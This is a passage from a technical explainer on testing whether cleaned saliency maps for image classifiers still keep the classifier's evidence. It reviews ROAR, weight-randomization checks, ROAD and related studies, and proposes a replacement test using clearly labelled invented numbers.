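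A cleaned map can score lower on μFidelity merely because it is smoother, so a small drop doesn't prove that cleaning removed evidence. The analyst can estimate this bias by shuffling the raw map's pixels, cleaning the shuffled map in the same way, and comparing its scores before and after cleaning. Shuffling has already scrambled the evidence, so any difference between those two scores can't be due to cleaning removing it.

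### Retraining after removal

All three scores test the classifier on damaged pictures of a kind it never saw in training. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the pixels that received the most credit, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on damaged images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels held information.

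ROAR has a weakness: it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original gull classifier uses only the beak, and its map correctly marks the beak. ROAR removes the beak from every picture, the new network learns to use the wing, and accuracy barely changes. The faithful map gets a poor score because the photographs contain a second cue. Photographs often contain more than one usable cue. Carter and colleagues note that Hooker and colleagues themselves found that sparse sets of pixels were enough for high accuracy on popular benchmarks.

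ROAR can also give a map a lower score for being specific to the class. If the removed pixels form the outline of a gull, the new network can use the shape of the gap to predict the label. The label leaks in the same way in the experiments on sufficient pixel subsets.

ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Comparing a raw and a cleaned map at five removal levels, with three random starts each, requires 30 training runs. The result is an average over the dataset, so it can't show whether the sky mattered in one particular photograph. ROAR is better suited to testing whether the marked pixels contain information about the label that the rest of the picture lacks.

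### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different kind of test, which changes the network rather than the photograph. The analyst replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation is the best-known method that fails this test.

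Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld later disputed how much the test proves. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they argued that some of the failures may come from the tasks used in the experiments. If a picture contains one object on an uninformative background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights.

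*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), by Alexander Binder and colleagues, goes further and shows that uninformative, noise-like maps easily do well on the test, because two unrelated noise patterns have little in common. It also shows that randomising the upper layers tends to leave the strongest activations below them influential, so even a good map should still somewhat resemble the original. The paper concludes that the test is unsuitable for ranking attribution methods.

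These objections make the test less useful for ranking, but it still has some use as a warning, because a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised can't explain what the network learned.

A cleaned map can pass the weight-randomization test without having kept the evidence. The low-passed gradient map of the striped classifier is 1, 1, 1, 1. If random weights of 5, −1, 3 and −7 replace the learned ones, it becomes 1, 3, −1, −3. The cleaned map passes because it changes with the weights, even though the filter has removed the alternation that accounts for most of the score. A map cleaned with an object mask would also pass, because the credit inside the mask changes with the weights, even though the credit outside it is always zero.

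Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering with FORGrad didn't change which methods passed or failed. They present this as reassurance that filtering does no harm. The result shows that filtering doesn't make the maps independent of the weights, but it doesn't show whether the filter removed evidence.

### Tests with known answers

The surest way to evaluate a score is to apply it where the correct map is known. This is possible with AttributionLab, a colour-counting network that Zhang and colleagues built by hand. It outputs the most common colour among the patches in an image. Although this task is unrealistic, the network has a realistic size, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

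Zhang and colleagues could also control how the network responds to unfamiliar input. One version ignores unfamiliar colours. In the other, an unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates the erratic behaviour of a trained network on strange images. They ranked attribution methods by how well each matched the known answer, ranked them again by each removal score, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order. Sensitivity-N, which is related to μFidelity, uses random sets of a fixed size.

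| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ignores unknown colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Network reacts erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

When the classifier reacted erratically, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true ranking. This casts doubt on FORGrad's measured improvement, most of which came from insertion.

Even with well-behaved reactions, insertion reached only 0.42, possibly because each logit is a count of pixels. With two colours, a lead of five pixels already gives a probability above 99 percent, so a map that marks only a handful of the right pixels may score as well as one that marks them all. The same could happen with a real photograph if a small part of the gull is enough for a confident prediction.

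The experiment also shows that even a small error in the fill-in can matter. The true background was dark grey, 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the faithfulness test with this grey as the baseline and failed with pure black. In a photograph, nobody knows the true "absent" colour to within 20 steps.

AttributionLab covers only a simple convolutional design, without the attention layers of a transformer. If a score fails there, that is a good reason to distrust it, but a score that does well there may still fail on the gull classifier.

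Domeniconi and colleagues instead used trained networks with their pictures of shapes on uninformative backgrounds. They applied ten attribution methods to four networks, compared each map with the shape's outline, and checked which scores agreed with that comparison. They repeated this on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one at a time.

Average Drop, a popular score, agreed least with the known answers. It multiplies the photograph by the map and measures how much the class probability drops, so a map of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with a value of 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This map only dims the photograph, but on 1,000 ImageNet pictures its Average Drop was comparable to that of real methods, as was its ADCC, a combined score that also rewards compact maps.

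ROAD, which stands for "remove and debias", correctly gave such maps low scores. It fills removed areas with a slightly noisy blend of their surroundings instead of a fixed colour. It removes 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the pixels, once starting with the most credited and once with the least credited, and averages the difference in probability. Removing the least credited pixels first is useful for checking cleaned maps, because those pixels include whatever the cleaning discarded. If this lowers the probability, the map has probably lost some of the evidence.

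ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, and its first step removes the entire top fifth. A watermark that covers 1 percent of the picture would disappear at that step whether it was the brightest thing in the map or barely in the top fifth. Blending from the surroundings also removes little from a smooth sky, as a blurred fill-in does.

ARCC, which combines ROAD with the map's compactness and stability, agreed best with the outlines of the shapes, but on FunnyBirds it was no better than ROAD. The shapes were often very small, to expose coarse maps, and none of the backgrounds mattered. Rewarding compact maps helps a score on such pictures, but would hurt it on a classifier that relies on a wide area of sky.

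The outlines leave out pixels just beyond the edge, and they may also include pixels the network doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can identify a square from its corners alone.

### A map restricted to the expert's mask

A result from Geiger and colleagues shows how hard these tests are to interpret. They used chest X-rays, brain scans and pressure recordings of the oesophagus, each with an expert's mask marking the diseased area. They took an integrated-gradients map with a baseline of zeros and set all credit outside the mask to zero. By medical standards this map contains no false credit, so it should do very well when a test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them.

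They ran two such tests, which they call ablation tests. The first removed the most credited pixels first, and the second removed larger and larger squares around the map's centre of mass. They tried three fill-ins for the removed pixels: the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of all healthy training images at each position. The restricted map didn't do consistently well on any of the three datasets, particularly in the first test.

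Restricting the maps to the mask had discarded 85 percent of the credit for the pressure recordings, 92 percent for the X-rays and 65 percent for the brain scans. Geiger and colleagues offer two explanations and say that their experiment can't distinguish between them.

The classifier may have used the surroundings. An expert outlines the disease, but a classifier can use anything that tends to appear with it. In a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung, for example, it might respond to a drain that doctors inserted as treatment, which lies partly outside the outline. If the classifier did use the surroundings, the test was right, and restricting the map to the outline removed evidence.

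The other explanation is that the test was faulty. The filled-in pictures don't look like real scans, and the classifier detects subtle patterns that any filling may disturb. The results changed when the fill-in changed, which is good evidence that the test contributed to the problem. Both explanations can be true at once, so this isn't evidence that the classifier ignored the surroundings.

The ranking inside the mask may also have been wrong, because a baseline of zeros assigns very little attribution to the low values that can mark disease in the pressure recordings. Restricting such a map to the right region doesn't correct that ranking. Once the test has gone through the pixels in the mask, the remaining pixels are all tied at zero.

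Another dataset from the same study could help to settle the question. Geiger and colleagues inserted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans, trained a classifier to find them, and showed that maps match the mask less well as the baseline moves away from the healthy original. The originals would also be ideal fill-ins, since replacing every tumour pixel with its original value produces a real healthy scan. If a map restricted to the inserted object did well with this fill-in and badly with the image's mean, the bad result would be due to filling in with the mean.

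### Why matching the outline proves little

Because of these difficulties, Geiger and colleagues set the ablation tests aside and judged their maps mainly by agreement with the expert's mask. This is a reasonable way to measure medical plausibility, which is what they wanted to know. It would be circular as a check on cleaning, because multiplying a map by the mask removes all credit outside the mask. The map's share of false credit is then zero for every classifier, including one that uses only the drain.

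If a network relies on pixels that mean nothing to people, a faithful map has to show those pixels. Carter and colleagues warn that a method that favours human expectations may instead "mislead users to think their models behave as intended". Cleaning a map until it matches the gull's outline has the same effect, and it hides the failures that auditors most need to find.

Domeniconi and colleagues describe how people can misjudge an attribution map. Suppose every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the classifier learns to rely on the cross. A map that highlights the cross correctly shows what the classifier uses, but a doctor would probably call it bad.

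Agreement between a cleaned map and an object's outline is informative only if tests have already shown that the classifier ignores everything outside the outline. If replacing the background in the gull photograph left the classifier's probability for "gull" unchanged, using the outline would be justified for that photograph.

### A sharper map that was less faithful

In a study of sign-language recognition, the tidier map did worse. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs and compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives each position in the late layer its own weight instead of averaging the slopes. Grad-CAM++ marked compact areas on the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little of its surroundings. A viewer who knows that the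 fingers distinguish the signs would probably prefer the compact maps.

The table gives averages over 200 test images, with a blurred copy of each image as the fill-in. The last column shows how much of the class probability was lost when the image was multiplied by the map.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
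| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the compact maps leave some of it out. The average drop is the weakest support for this, because a compact map blacks out more of the image, so a larger drop is expected even if both maps are equally faithful. Insertion may also favour Grad-CAM's broader patches. Deletion is more convincing, since it uses only the order of the pixels and doesn't reward a map for covering more of the hand. Grad-CAM also scored better on deletion, but by a smaller margin.

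The random control is easier to beat than it looks because it removes scattered pixels, while both methods remove whole areas. A fairer control would use the map of a different image, which is just as smooth but marks the wrong place.

They also randomised the final stage and the classifier head, and the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. They show this only for Grad-CAM. Even if Grad-CAM++ also passed this test, the result wouldn't show which of the two maps had kept more of the evidence.

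### Checking the discarded part

For a single cleaned map, the most direct test is to change only what the cleaning discarded. It needs no retraining and no outline.

1. Mark the pixels that were bright in the raw map and are dark in the cleaned one. A simple rule is to take those in the top 20 percent before cleaning but not after. The analyst should fix the rule before looking at any scores.
2. Replace these pixels with the content of other photographs at the same position. Use at least 20 photographs from random classes, one at a time, and average the probability of "gull".
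3. Do the same with random regions of equal size and similar shape, avoiding the pixels that the cleaned map still marks. Otherwise, a control region might cover the beak and lower the score for a reason unrelated to the cleaning.
4. Compare the two falls.

Take these invented numbers for the gull photograph:

| | Probability of "gull" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.90 | – |
| Discarded part replaced | 0.55 | 0.35 |
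| Random regions replaced | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Replacing the discarded part lowers the probability by 0.33 more than replacing random regions does, so the cleaning removed evidence. If the second figure had been 0.87, there would be no sign of a loss. The analyst also needs the spread of the control results. If replacing the discarded part lowers the probability more than replacing any of 19 random regions, the chance of that by luck is 1 in 20.

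The replacement content comes from other photographs because the choice of fill-in determines what counts as "absent". Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature with a fixed value, with values drawn independently of the rest of the input, and with values that fit the rest. A fixed grey creates an unfamiliar picture. A fill-in that suits a gull would probably be more sky, so a classifier that relies on the sky would show no fall. Content from random photographs avoids both problems but leaves visible seams. The control regions have seams too, so the comparison with them matters more than the fall itself.

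Filtering calls for a different replacement because it can remove fine detail from the map without discarding whole pixels. A low-pass filter, for example, may leave the wing bright but remove the pattern of the feather bars. The analyst can then keep the low frequencies of the wing in the image and replace its high frequencies with those from another photograph. The same swap elsewhere in the image serves as the control.

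When the classifier's probability for its answer starts close to 1, the fall can look small. A drop from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009, but it cuts the odds in favour of "gull" about tenfold, from 999 to 99. In the example above, the odds fell by a smaller factor, from 9 to about 1.2. The analyst should therefore also record the difference between the gull logit and the strongest other logit, which keeps changing after the probability has levelled off.

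The check can miss evidence that the classifier holds in reserve. Suppose that either the wing or the sky is nearly enough for "gull". Replacing the sky alone then changes little. A second round reveals it, in which the analyst replaces the wing first and then adds either the sky or a random region. The numbers here are also invented:

| Replaced | Probability of "gull" |
|---|---|
| Sky | 0.89 |
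| Wing | 0.60 |
| Wing and random region | 0.58 |
| Wing and sky | 0.15 |

The sky hardly affects the classifier's output while the wing is visible, but it has a large effect once the wing is gone. Whether the map should show the sky depends on whether the analyst wants to explain this one decision or predict what happens when the bird is partly hidden.

Opposing cues in the discarded part can cancel each other out, as they can within an XRAI segment, so the analyst should test that part in several pieces. A rise in the score also matters, because it means the cleaning removed evidence against "gull".

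### What to report with a cleaned map

Cleaning adds its own assumptions to those of the attribution method, so a reader needs the following to judge a cleaned map:

- **The raw map**, with its signs, on the same colour scale as the cleaned one.
- **The settings**: the score that was explained, the baseline, the rule for combining colours, the noise level, number of copies, cut-off or threshold, and the order of the steps.
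- **The removed share**, as a percentage of the absolute credit and of the pixels. For methods that are supposed to add up to the score, the signed total before and after cleaning is useful as well.
- **The check results**: the probability for the full photograph, with the discarded part replaced and with random regions replaced, the spread of the random results, and the source of the fill-in.
- **The number of cleaning settings tried.** An analyst who adjusts the threshold until the check passes may only have found a lucky set of replacements, so the final setting needs a second check with new ones.

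For the invented example, a caption might read: "Cleaning removed 60 percent of the absolute credit, mostly in the sky. Replacing the removed part lowered the probability of 'gull' from 0.90 to 0.55, and replacing random regions of equal size lowered it to 0.88." A reader of this caption would not take the dark sky to mean that the classifier ignored it. Publishing the raw map, or cleaning it less and repeating the check, would be better than publishing the cleaned map with this caption.
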